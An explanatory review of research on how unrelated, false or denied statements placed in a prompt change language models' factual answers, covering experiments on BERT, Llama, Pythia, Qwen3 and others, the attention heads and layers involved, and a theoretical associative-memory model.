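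They misprimed only questions that the larger BERT had first answered correctly, so every later error meant that BERT had lost a correct answer. The largest group of questions covered 7,034 facts. BERT lost 22.1% of its correct answers when a random word came before the question, such as "Dinosaurs?" before a question about Munich. It lost 48.3% when the word correctly answered the same question about another entity, and 59.9% when the word was a wrong answer that BERT itself had ranked highly for that question. This fits the additive account of recall, in which a weaker cue is enough to promote an answer that already scores almost as high as the top one. The loss was still 41.2% when 20 neutral sentences, such as "Good to know.", separated the word from the question.

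In the two more damaging versions, the prompt contained a plausible wrong answer, so BERT could have just repeated it. But repetition doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because in the Lexus example Google rose to second place, ahead of Toyota, even though the prompt didn't mention Google. The word "Microsoft" apparently made similar companies more likely too.

### The experiment

Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of association on a much larger scale. They took about 27,600 unfinished sentences from ParaRel, a dataset of facts that covers 39 relations, including employer, place of death and original language. They put each of about 3,900 complete facts, up to 100 from each relation, in front of every sentence, one fact per prompt, which produced 106 million prompts. They used the base versions of Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, which are trained only to continue text.

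Consecutive sentences in ordinary writing are usually related, so a model trained to continue text has some reason to treat a sentence about Honda as a sign that the passage concerns Japan. This is a sensible way to guess the language of an unfamiliar film, but a mistake when the model has stored the film's language.

To identify the influence of the added sentence, the researchers compared the model's top three predictions with the sentence to its top ten without it. They called an answer a context-based candidate if it appeared only on the first list, and a query-based candidate if it appeared on both. After the Honda sentence, "Japanese" was a context-based candidate for the language of *A Secret*, while "French" and "English" were query-based. They classed a prompt as context-dominant if the model's top prediction was context-based, and as query-dominant otherwise.

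A query-based candidate may be wrong, and it may not be an answer the model would have given. "English" qualified for *A Secret* only because it was among the top ten answers to the plain question. The categories show where an answer came from, but not whether the model had stored the fact.

### How many right answers were lost

The added sentences lowered Llama-3's accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%, although 38.3% of its answers changed. Assuming that these figures average over the same prompts, they set limits on how many right answers the model lost:

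right answers lost − right answers gained = 47.2% − 43.1% = 4.1%

right answers lost + right answers gained + wrong answers that became other wrong answers = 38.3%

The losses could have ranged from 4.1% of all prompts, if the sentences never corrected a wrong answer, to (38.3 + 4.1) ÷ 2 = 21.2%, if no wrong answer changed to another wrong one. The actual loss was the 11.5% given earlier. The table compares all three models. Its first four columns of figures are percentages of all prompts, and the last two are calculated from the paper's figures.

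| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer | All changes | Share of right answers lost | Share of wrong answers changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3 8B | 11.5% | 7.4% | 19.4% | 38.3% | 24% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8% | 5.9% | 33.3% | 48.0% | 23% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 8.4% | 5.6% | 43.1% | 57.1% | 27% | 70% |

Half of Llama-3's changes replaced one wrong answer with another, as did three-quarters of Pythia's. Pythia changed its answers much more often than Llama-3, partly because it had more wrong answers to change, but mainly because it changed a larger share of them (70%, against 51%). The three models lost similar shares of their right answers, between 23% and 27%.

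Right answers were also at most about half as likely to change as wrong ones. Stored facts could explain this, since a stored fact should have a larger lead over its competitors than a guess does. But a confident guess could have a large lead too, so the difference doesn't prove that the model had stored those facts.

The 24% for Llama-3 is therefore an upper limit on overridden facts. Some of the lost answers were probably educated guesses, particularly for relations with few possible answers, such as an island's continent. The scoring was also lenient. The researchers checked only the first token of the answer, required it to start with a capital letter, and counted it as correct if it appeared anywhere in the recorded answer. "New" would count as correct for "New York", even if the model would not have written "York" next.

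An unrelated sentence sometimes helped. Cheng and colleagues gave a model a sentence saying that the poet Samuil Marshak died in Moscow, then asked who employed the broadcaster Jean Metcalfe. The correct answer, "BBC", entered the model's top three answers, though it had not been in the top ten when the question was asked alone. The sentence gave no information about Metcalfe's employer, but it may have made the model more likely to predict a name as the next word.

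Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) give a clearer example in *Llama See, Llama Do*. Llama-3.1-8B continued a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina with "love" or "football", apparently taking "language" as a metaphor. When a sentence about Russia's main language came first, its top answers included "Spanish". A model that answers a question incorrectly may have misunderstood it, and a cue can then bring out a fact that the question alone did not.

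### Combining a class with a feature

Cheng and colleagues propose a mechanism for the new answers, which they call class-based generalisation. The question supplies a class of answer, such as languages, and the model selects a feature that fits the class. That feature should come from the entity in the question, but it may come from the added sentence instead. If that sentence mentions Honda, the available features include a country, a founding year and a type of product. The country is useful for a question about language, because "language" combined with "Japan" gives "Japanese". For a question about a place, the same sentence could yield "Japan".

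They checked 500 context-based candidates by hand. The answer reflected an identifiable feature of the added sentence in 81.6% of cases, belonged to the class the question asked for in 84.4%, and did both in 71.0%. In one case that met both criteria, the question asked what position a medieval antipope held, the added sentence was about Manchester Business School, and the candidates were "Dean" and "Professor". In a case that met only the first criterion, the question asked for a continent, the added sentence was about a South Korean guitarist, and the candidates were "South" and "Korea", which reflected the guitarist's country but are not continents.

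If the two properties were independent, they would occur together in about 69% of cases (0.816 × 0.844), close to the 71.0% observed. This is compatible with two separate effects adding together, where the question makes answers of a certain class more likely and the added sentence makes answers linked to its own content more likely. It doesn't require a distinct step that combines the two.

The 71.0% is a share of the 500 sampled candidates, not of the models' errors. All 500 had entered the top three only after the researchers added a sentence, so the sample was bound to show strong effects of context. Some ranked only second or third, so the model's actual answer was different. The test for a shared feature was also generous. For a sentence about a Danish violinist, the researchers would have accepted "Italy" as well as "Denmark", because the violin originated in Italy.

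Cheng and colleagues found that a context-based candidate was Llama-3's first choice in about 26% of all prompts. Since 38% of answers changed, in roughly a third of the changes the new answer was already in the top ten for the plain question. The researchers do not report how often a context-based candidate replaced a right answer, so the share of overrides that class-based generalisation explains is unknown.

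Another statistical test shows that the answers depended on the added sentences and not just the questions. The researchers paired 100 sentences with 100 questions for each class and measured how much more often a sentence's associated answer appeared after that sentence than in general. Llama-3's average score was 3.9 on a logarithmic scale, which means about 50 times as often if they used natural logarithms. The test does not show how the model arrived at its answers, because copying a word from the sentence would also produce a high score.

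Copying is a serious alternative explanation for the answers to many of the prompts. Niu and colleagues found that language models give a higher score to almost any token already in the prompt, which they call contextual entrainment. Even a single random word, such as "Promotion", became a more likely answer to a question about the colour of a mango. These tokens usually started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, which could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. The word "Asia" alone distracted Llama-3.1-8B from a question about which continent Greece is in.

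Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that copying was common when the added sentence contained an answer of the right class. For example, a sentence saying that an actress's mother tongue is French could lead the model to answer "French" when asked about a film's language. Such prompts cannot have been rare, since 17 of the 39 relations have places as answers. The Honda sentence is better evidence of class-based generalisation because it doesn't contain the word "Japanese". Counting the cases without a word to copy separately would show how much of the effect is not copying.

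Such associations also affect free writing. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, found significant leakage of irrelevant details from the prompt into the output of 13 models. The effect is therefore less likely to be limited to unfinished factual sentences, but free writing has no single right answer, so these results cannot show that a cue overrode a fact.

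### Two routes to the answer

Cheng and colleagues then used the logit lens to track word scores at the end of the prompt through the 32 layers of Llama-3 8B. They used 1,000 context-dominant and 1,000 query-dominant prompts for which the top three predictions included both context-based and query-based candidates. Words for the class, such as "languages", scored highest in the lower layers, and specific answers rose later. In the context-dominant prompts, context-based candidates overtook query-based ones between layers 17 and 24. On average, the top prediction had stopped changing by layer 29.

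In one example, the model was asked for the original language of *Tow Truck Pluck*, a Dutch story, after a sentence about the Honda Civic. From layer 16, the top-ranked word was often "languages", and later it was "English". "Japanese" ranked first only after the last MLP layer, so a single prompt can differ considerably from the average.

The class words scored about as highly without the added sentence, which suggests that the class comes from the question. But the evidence that the model forms an abstract class is only indirect, because many of the questions contain the word "language", and contextual entrainment could raise the score of "languages" too. The researchers also took the highest score from a list of class words, which made a high score for the class more likely.

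The researchers traced the two competing routes using Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, adding noise either to the question's entity or to the entity and attribute in the added sentence. Information from the question's entity began to reach the end of the prompt around layer 8, and information from the added sentence around layer 17. In context-dominant prompts, restoring the most influential vector on the context route made the context-based candidate about 10 times as likely relative to the query-based one. Restoring the most influential vector on the query route produced a threefold shift in the other direction. In query-dominant prompts, the two routes were almost equally strong, with shifts of about 3.9-fold for the query route and 3.5-fold for the context route.

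The query route looked the same when the researchers removed the added sentence and patched the plain question. This suggests that a cue placed before an entity's name mainly adds a competing answer and leaves the model's recall of facts about that entity intact. The evidence comes from averages, so the pattern might not hold for every prompt.

To test whether the context route causes the new answers, the researchers blocked it at layers 17 and 24, so that the final position could attend only to the question there. The average probability of the context-based candidate fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, while the query-based candidate rose from 8.6% to 14.8%. On the 1,000 context-dominant prompts, the model switched to a query-based answer 465 times, kept a context-based one 407 times and produced something else on the rest. Blocking the route at two random layers below 17 or above 24 had a smaller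 effect. Mistral and Pythia gave similar results, with 437 and 470 switches.

The reverse test restricted the final position's attention in the same two layers to the added sentence. The model switched to a context-based answer on only 225 of the 1,000 query-dominant prompts and kept a query-based one on 704. Much of the question's information had probably reached the final position before layer 17. Blocking two random lower layers instead reduced the probability of the query-based candidate by 9.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 8.4-point reduction in the original test.

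These interventions show that the model's answer depends on both routes, but the 465 switches can't all be counted as recovered facts, because the query-based candidate may also be wrong. Blocking the route from the added sentence also forces the attention heads to give all their weight to the question, which strengthens the question's influence. A better test for overrides would use only prompts where the added sentence had made the model lose a right answer, and count how often blocking brought that answer back.

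In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) also attribute wrong answers to two competing pathways. In one example, Qwen 3 confused a river bank with a financial one. The wrong sense began to compete at layer 15 and was dominant by layer 28. There, a strong association from training overrode the context, whereas in Cheng and colleagues' experiment the context supplies the misleading association.

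### The attention heads involved

Cheng and colleagues identified the important layers but did not look for individual attention heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, did so in Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The first sentence is true, but it raises the score of "Tokyo" as an answer to the second. They measured the lead of the right answer in logits:

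lead = logit of "Beijing" − logit of "Tokyo"

They kept the prompts where the right answer, such as "Beijing," led without the first sentence and where adding that sentence reduced the lead by at least 0.5. About three-quarters of their test prompts, which covered 19 relations, met both conditions. Among these, the average reduction was 3.86, which makes the right answer about 47 times less likely relative to the wrong one. The right answer may still have come first in many cases, since a reduction of that size would leave a lead of 6 at about 2.

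The researchers then searched across all 19 relations together for heads whose removal restored the lead, and found 80 among the model's 1,024. Switching these off recovered 146% of the lost lead on average, while switching off random heads did not help. All but five of the 80 also turned up in at least one search based on a single relation, so the same heads seem to carry distracting information for many kinds of question. Switching off heads chosen for a single relation did more damage to the model's ability to complete ordinary facts than switching off the 80.

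A recovery above 100% means that the intervention put the right answer further ahead than it had been without the distracting sentence. Since the prompts always contained the wrong answer, the result applies to copying an answer from the prompt. Zheng and Shi did not test whether the same heads turn "Honda" into "Japanese".

### Larger and newer models

The effect persisted in larger models of the same generation. Cheng and colleagues tested Llama-3 70B on a smaller sample and found that 23.8% of prompts were context-dominant, slightly fewer than for the 8B model. The figure was 32.4% for Pythia-12B and 33.5% for Pythia-6.9B. Rewording the questions made little difference. The researchers do not say how many right answers the larger models lost, so these results show that context still influenced the answers, but not that overrides were as common as in the smaller models.

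More recent chat models differ widely in how often unrelated text changes their answers. Havaldar and Santus (2026), in *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, asked multiple-choice questions about listed companies, then repeated them with a true paragraph about a different company. They recorded how many initially correct answers became wrong when the paragraph was added. Each figure is a range because they reported results separately for groups of stock-market indices.

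| Model | Right answers lost, founding year | Right answers lost, industry |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 0–2% | 0–4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0–31% | 0–4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64–80% | 14–35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33–79% | 14–40% |

GPT-5 almost always gave the right founding year without help, so an irrelevant paragraph would need a large effect to change its answer. Accuracy without help doesn't fully explain the differences between models, though. In groups where GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate on founding years (77% and 76%), the irrelevant paragraph made GPT-5 nano lose 9% of its right answers and Claude Sonnet 4 lose 64%.

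The paragraph was a stronger cue than a sentence about Honda, because it described the company behind one of the wrong options and might contain that option's founding year. The prompt also included an instruction to use the context "if helpful". Chance probably inflated the losses. A model that guesses correctly among four options has a three in four chance of being wrong if it guesses again. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4 and the Llama models at a setting that makes their answers partly random, and didn't repeat the plain questions to see how many answers would have changed anyway. Chance matters most for founding years, where Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was as low as 40% in some groups.

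Training can reduce the effect. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from Yandex, describes a model under development that had learned to rely too heavily on supplied documents. Adding documents that did not contain the answer lowered its scores on factual questions by 30 to 40%. After the developers trained it on questions paired with irrelevant documents, the drop was 10%.

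The model may have lost more right answers than these net figures show, and gained others. The test also encouraged it to look for answers in the documents, because each question followed four worked examples whose documents did contain the answers. Only the final set of documents was useless, so some of the drop may come from the model following the pattern in those examples.

The Yandex developers also found a cue that changed which fact the model gave about a person. When asked how old the poet Mikhail Lermontov was, an experimental model answered 26, his age at death, and added his birth and death dates. When the same question followed an example stating that Pushkin was born in 1799, the model answered 1814, the year Lermontov was born. Examples without dates did not have this effect. The developers traced the error to training data in which answers about age routinely included dates.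 After they trained the model on more varied versions of the same material, the error disappeared on the questions they tested.

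## A wrong answer placed in the prompt, asserted or denied

A prompt can also contain a wrong answer about the entity in the question. It may assert that answer, as in "The capital of Poland is London", or only mention or deny it, as in "The capital of Poland is not London". Either sentence can lead a model that normally answers "Warsaw" to answer "London", and both cases count as overrides. The new answer is always a mistake when the prompt only mentions or denies it, but not always when the prompt asserts it.

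The user may want the model to follow an assertion, for instance when writing fiction or correcting an outdated fact. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned that Argentina's men's football team are the world champions, which stopped being true when Spain won the 2026 final. A prompt that reports the result should override the stored fact, but false text inserted by an attacker should not. The right choice can also change within a conversation. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks for the main argument of an opinion article and then for criticisms of it. The model should rely on the article for the first question and draw more on its training for the second.

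### The world-capitals experiment

Much of the work on false assertions builds on *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023). They combined 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They gave these prompts to GPT-2 and versions of Pythia with up to 2.8 billion weights, and checked whether each reply contained the true capital or the inserted one.

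Pythia's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each country and city appears in it. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models gave its true capital. This fits the additive account of recall if frequent exposure gives the right answer a larger lead. The models were also more likely to answer with the inserted city when it was a little-known capital such as Palikir than when it was Beijing. As model size increased, the models gave the true capital more often, first for the countries that appear most in the training text and then for rarer ones.

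The frequency trend may partly reflect missing facts, because the models may never have learned the capitals of some rarely mentioned countries.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick also looked for attention heads that favour one of the two answers, by comparing how much each head adds to the logits of "London" and "Warsaw".

In Pythia-1.4B, a head in layer 15 consistently favoured the true capital, and a head in layer 19 favoured the inserted capital. The researchers called them a memory head and an in-context head. Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of prompts answered with the inserted capital from 26% to 86% and lowered the share answered with the true capital from 43% to 4%. (The abstract gives 88% instead of 86%.) As with the entity cells, a negative multiplier reverses the sign of the head's output, which is a stronger intervention than removing the head.

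Restoring the true answer was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of true capitals only from 43% to 50%. The head's weights mainly promote geographical words, and on CounterFact, which covers many kinds of facts, the same multiplier reduced both true and inserted answers. The head therefore seems to carry information about places rather than a general preference for what the model remembers.

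### Measuring how far a context shifts the answer

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a measure that includes shifts in probability too small to change the top answer. Their persuasion score compares the probabilities of all possible answers with and without a given context:

persuasion = sum over all answers of [probability with context × ln(probability with context ÷ probability without context)]

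Suppose a model gives Warsaw a probability of 90% and London 10% (these numbers are invented). A context that changes them to 60% and 40% scores 0.31, even though the model still answers "Warsaw". A context that changes them to 20% and 80% scores 1.36, and one that changes nothing scores 0. An entity's susceptibility is its average score over many contexts, which indicates how easily context moves the model's answer.

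Du and colleagues tested Pythia models on 122 relations, using 50 real and 50 invented entities for each. Their contexts asserted an answer, asserted it emphatically ("Definitely, the capital of…") or denied it. Relevant contexts were more persuasive than irrelevant ones. In the one model they examined closely, answers about entities that appeared often in the training text were less susceptible to context, which agrees with the world-capitals results. Answers about pairs of enemies were also less susceptible than answers about pairs of friends. For example, a model that has learned about Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort should not conclude that they are friendly because the prompt says they hugged.

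However, the score does not show the direction of a change. A context that raises the probability of Warsaw from 90% to 99% also gets a positive score (0.07), so high susceptibility does not prove that a model is easy to mislead.

### A re-test on 31 models

The world-capitals experiment used small models, one kind of fact and one form of question. Fouilhé and colleagues repeated it on 31 models with up to 32 billion weights, including GPT-2, larger versions of Pythia and two recent families, Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3. They used 47,299 prompts about the capitals of 218 countries, added five other relations, and also asked every question without a false statement.

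Many of the smaller models had no stored fact to override. On the plain questions, no GPT-2 model and no Pythia model with up to 2.8 billion weights could name the author of any of the 500 books. Capitals and official languages are a better test, because models with at least 1.4 billion weights answered at least 85% of those plain questions correctly.

| Relation | Prompts | True answers despite the false statement (average) | Correlation with model size |
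|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Country's capital | 47,299 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Official language | 193 | 58% | 0.43 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book's author | 500 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company's headquarters | 500 | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company's founder | 203 | 7% | 0.81 |

For every relation, larger models tended to give the true answer more often. The correlation was weakest for capitals and official languages, which most of the models had stored. The stronger correlations for other relations may therefore show mainly that larger models have stored more facts, and only partly that they are better at giving a stored fact when the prompt contains a wrong answer. Size also predicted true answers poorly within some model families. Among the six Qwen3 models trained as assistants, the correlation between size and true answers about capitals was only 0.14.

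The effect of a country's frequency held clearly in 17 of the 31 models. To count the effect as clear, Fouilhé and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.3 and a gap of at least 5 percentage points between the most and least common tenths of countries. Seven other models showed weaker support, six showed no trend, and one leaned slightly the other way. The exceptions included Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

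The researchers suggest two explanations. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, so it may have stored even rare capitals firmly. Alternatively, the frequency estimates may be wrong for Qwen3, because its training text is private and the researchers had to use word counts from other sources.

Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of true capitals by an average of 10 points in Qwen3 and 14 points in the Reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but raised it by 41 points in the Instruct versions. On book authors, it lowered the share of true answers by about 60 points in the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model and raised it by about 60 points in the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size.

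These figures are weak evidence of how the assistants behave in ordinary use. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same raw text, without the usual chat formatting, and let it write at most ten tokens. This setup makes the comparison with base models fairer, but the token limit leaves a reasoning model no room to reason.

Extra text between the false statement and the question also had mixed effects. A paragraph about plant cells raised the share of inserted capitals from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but lowered it by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. Moving the paragraph in front of the false statement brought Pythia-2.8B's share back down to 41%. This is surprising, since a false statement might be expected to have the most influence immediately before the question.

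Text that supported the false claim had a much more consistent effect. When the researchers replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models gave the inserted answer more often. In the 8-billion-weight Qwen3 base model, the share of inserted answers across the six relations rose from 39% to 97%. Stating the falsehood twice was also enough to make every Pythia model favour the inserted capital in 85 to 97% of cases.

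### How the wording of the question changes the result

The wording of the question made an even larger difference than the extra text. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the preceding false statement the same and compared the original question-and-answer format with four unfinished sentences: "The capital of Poland is", "Poland's capital is", "I learned that the capital of Poland is" and "Of course, the capital of Poland is".

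Qwen3-14B never favoured the true capital over the inserted one in the question-and-answer format, but favoured it 95% of the time after "Of course". For Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from 2% to 95%. The paper's abstract gives the maximum effect of wording as 80 percentage points, but its main text and conclusion give 95, which the detailed results support. Older models were less sensitive, with differences of only 7 to 16 points between wordings for the GPT-2 models.

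A model that favours Warsaw after "Of course" must have some information about Poland's capital, so missing knowledge does not explain why it favours London in the other format. Favouring London may not be an error either, because a statement followed by a question resembles a reading exercise, in which the right answer is whatever the text states. "Of course" instead suggests common knowledge. The researchers did not establish which feature of the wording matters, but their results show that a single question format cannot measure how strongly a model has stored a fact.

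The wording may also explain one of the exceptions to the frequency effect. In the question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B gave the true capital for no more than 2.4% of prompts in any of the ten frequency groups, which left almost no room for common countries to do better than rare ones. A different format might reveal a trend. This explanation doesn't apply to the base version of Qwen3-14B, which gave the true capital for 21 to 32% of prompts in every group and still showed no advantage for common countries.

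### Whether separate heads carry the two answers

Early work on attention heads suggested a simple mechanism. According to *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), memory heads in the later layers promote the stored answer, context heads promote the one in the prompt, and the two conflict where their outputs merge. Removing one type of head should then favour the answer promoted by the other. PH3, a method based on this idea, increased the use of memory by 44.0% and the use of context by 38.5%.

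Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same head can play both roles. They worked mainly with Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and questions about capitals. They asked each question alone, after a one-sentence falsehood, and after a paragraph supporting the falsehood. They removed heads one at a time and measured how the probabilities of the true and false answers changed.

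The table shows the four heads whose removal most helped the inserted answer after a one-sentence falsehood. By that test, they were the model's strongest memory heads. The changes are in percentage points.

| Layer and head removed | Inserted answer, one sentence | True answer, one sentence | Inserted answer, paragraph | True answer, paragraph |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8, 0 | +18 | −3 | +4 | −3 |
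| 15, 6 | +16 | −4 | +8 | −4 |
| 9, 3 | +13 | −8 | −17 | +9 |
| 13, 5 | +11 | −3 | −13 | +7 |

With the paragraph in the prompt, removing either of the last two heads helped the true answer instead, so those two had become context heads. (One version of the paper calls all four "context heads" from the start, but the published version calls them "memory heads", which fits the numbers.) Li and colleagues attribute the switch to the longer passage, which changes the vectors a head receives from earlier layers and therefore its output.

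Interventions that help separately can also interfere with each other. With the misleading paragraph in the prompt, the true answer had a probability of 3%. Removing the head whose removal helped most raised this to 12%, and removing the top three raised it to 24%, but removing the top ten raised it to only 14%.

Removing heads can also damage ordinary recall. In one model that Li and colleagues tested, PH3 raised average accuracy after a one-sentence falsehood from 11.3% to 41.1%, but lowered accuracy on plain questions from 78.1% to 61.2%. We would expect this drop if the removed heads also helped to recall facts.

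Li and colleagues' own method, JuICE, uses only heads that help with every kind of prompt. It runs the model once to record those heads' outputs, then adds scaled copies of them during a second run. Recording the outputs before any intervention reduces the interference. They report that JuICE could almost completely reverse the model's preference for the inserted answer, even after a misleading paragraph.

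### Heads that suppress copying

Campregher, Chen and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) by repeating experiments from *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024). A typical prompt was "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The word "Redefine" can arguably be read as an invitation to accept the falsehood, so answering "Indonesian" is not clearly wrong.

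Ortu and colleagues identified a few attention heads that favoured the true answer. Campregher and colleagues later multiplied these heads' attention to the wrong answer by 10 in GPT-2, and the number of true answers rose from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000. More attention to the wrong answer made it less likely because these heads lower the score of a word that already appears in the prompt.

The heads suppress copying whether the copied word is right or wrong, so the result doesn't show that they recognise falsehoods. Campregher and colleagues tested this by replacing each false statement with a true one, so that the prompt gave the right answer before asking for it. Strengthening the same heads then reduced accuracy. At a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B each gave the right answer less than 70% of the time, and Pythia often continued with "the" or "also" instead.

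GPT-2 probably also copied some of the true answers it seemed to recover. In 62% of its prompts, the entity's name contained the right answer, as "Apple Watch" contains the name of its maker. With the heads strengthened, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. In Pythia-6.9B, strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to 40% when the name gave no hint. This is better evidence that suppressing a copied answer can let a model recall a stored fact.

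Campregher and colleagues also found two heads in Pythia-6.9B that favoured the inserted answer for some categories of fact and the true answer for others. Their effects cancelled out almost exactly when averaged over all prompts, so a search based on averages would have missed them. Together with the results from Gemma-2B, this suggests that "memory head" and "context head" describe what a head does on a particular kind of prompt.

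### A single direction that controls the choice

Minder and colleagues avoided the ambiguity of false assertions by telling the model which source to use. Each prompt contained a false passage, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the passage or to rely only on it. They trained the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on this task and counted a question as correct only if the model answered correctly under both instructions.

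Using activation patching at the end of the prompt, they found that the attention outputs of layers 12 to 16 determined which instruction the model followed. The answer itself became likely only later, after about layer 24. This suggested that the middle layers record which source to use, and that later layers fetch the corresponding answer. The researchers then searched the residual stream after layer 16 for one direction that encodes the choice. They could set it by hand:

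new vector = old vector − its component along the direction + c × the direction

Setting c to 6 made the model follow the passage, and setting it to −6 made it use its stored facts. With the written instruction removed, this gave the right answer in both modes for 83% of the questions, compared with 95% for the trained model with written instructions. The same direction gave 73% in the ordinary chat model, which had not been trained on the task. In the base model, it failed completely without examples in the prompt but worked well with ten. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

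A single control is compatible with heads that change roles. A value set in the middle layers could change what many later heads fetch, so that the same head adds the passage's answer in one case and the stored answer in another. But neither paper tested this explanation directly.

The intervention also worked best when the passage stated the answer outright, so that the model could copy it, and less well when the model had to reason further from the false information. It is therefore unclear whether the same direction matters when there is no answer to copy, as when a sentence about Honda leads a model to answer "Japanese".

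### When the prompt denies the wrong answer

GPT-2 correctly completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". But if the prompt begins with "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago", it answers "Chicago". *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) calls this context hijacking. The added sentence is true and doesn't suggest that the user wants a different answer.

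Prompts containing a wrong answer produced similar errors in Gemma and Llama-2-7B, though Llama needed a more elaborate prompt. The word "not" had some effect on a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, but the prompts could still mislead it.

Jiang and colleagues ran a larger test with CounterFact, which supplies a true and a false answer for each question. Some prompts began with an instruction not to think of the false answer, such as "Do not think of Guam", repeated up to five times. Others used a true denial, such as a statement that Kharkiv's twin city is not Athens. Both made the models more likely to prefer the false answer to the true one, and repeating the sentence increased the effect. "Do not think of" followed by the true answer had the opposite effect.

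Copying cannot fully explain these results. For questions about the language a person speaks, the researchers replaced the language's name with a country's, such as "France" for "French", and the sentence still pushed the models towards the associated language.

The test probably overstates the number of overrides. It counts every question where the false answer is more probable than the true one, even if the model would actually answer something else. The researchers also did not limit the test to facts the models had recalled correctly without the added sentence.

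### A memory that ignores word order

Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models work somewhat like an associative memory, using the words of the prompt as clues to retrieve the best-fitting answer. To study this mathematically, they invented a task called latent concept association. Each token stands for a list of yes-or-no features, which might include being French or being a capital. With m features, there are 2^m possible tokens.

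The task begins with a hidden answer. It then generates a context by drawing tokens at random, with a preference for those that resemble the answer:

chance of drawing a token ∝ exp(−number of features that differ from the answer ÷ β)

The number β controls how strong the preference is. The answer never appears in the context, so the transformer has to infer it.

Their main theorem is that a transformer with a single layer can solve this task with an error rate as low as desired, provided that the context is long enough. The proof constructs one that does so. Its attention gives every token in the context equal weight, and its value matrix, which transforms the information that attention collects, links each answer to the tokens that differ from it in one feature. The score of an answer is then simple to state:

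score = share of context tokens that differ from the answer in exactly one feature

With three features there are eight tokens, from 000 to 111. Suppose the answer is 000 and the context consists of 001, 001, 010, 100, 101 and 110. The first four tokens differ from 000 in one feature, so 000 scores 4/6, more than any other answer. Now add 011, 101, 110 and 110, which each differ from 111 in one feature. The score of 000 falls to 4/10, while that of 111 rises to 6/10 and becomes the highest. Only the context has changed, and the associations in the value matrix are the same. In experiments with trained one-layer transformers, Jiang and colleagues likewise found that adding more tokens typical of a second answer made the model more likely to choose it.

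The theorem assumes that there are at least three features, that all context tokens are drawn according to the rule above with no random noise, and that any token other than the answer can appear. It also assumes that the tokens' vectors are at right angles to one another, which requires at least as many dimensions as tokens. Real language models have far more tokens than dimensions, but a second theorem allows the vectors to overlap under further conditions.

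The guarantee also requires very long contexts. With eight tokens and β set to 1, the formal version of the theorem guarantees an error rate of at most 10% only for contexts of more than 93,000 tokens. This length is sufficient but not necessary, and the researchers trained their own models on contexts of 64 to 256 tokens.

For denials, the task's most important simplification is that it ignores word order. A memory that only counts clues cannot connect "not" with "Chicago", so it treats "The Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago" much like "The Eiffel Tower is in Chicago". The theorem applies to such a system, but it does not show that a large language model works this way. If one did, asserting and denying a wrong answer should have nearly the same effect.

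### Whether larger models take account of "not"

Fouilhé and colleagues made this comparison with the Pythia models. In 2,000 prompts about capitals, they changed statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" to "The capital of Poland is not London". They also tested the denials with 128 tokens of text about plant cells before the question. The table shows how often each model favoured the inserted capital over the true one.

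| Pythia model | Asserted | Denied | Denied, with unrelated text before the question |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 160M | 96% | 97% | 94% |
| 410M | 89% | 81% | 84% |
| 1B | 84% | 68% | 51% |
| 1.4B | 47% | 27% | 83% |
| 2.8B | 29% | 9% | 64% |
| 6.9B | 54% | 23% | 52% |
| 12B | 51% | 9% | 26% |

The word "not" made almost no difference to the smallest model. The largest model favoured the inserted capital 51% of the time when the prompt asserted it, but only 9% of the time when the prompt denied it. That 9% may include capitals the model never learned, so the denial may have overridden a smaller share of the facts it had stored.

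However, putting the text about plant cells before the question disrupted the larger models' handling of denials. Pythia-2.8B then favoured the denied capital 64% of the time, up from 9%, and Pythia-12B did so 26% of the time. The questions were the same, so missing facts cannot explain these increases.

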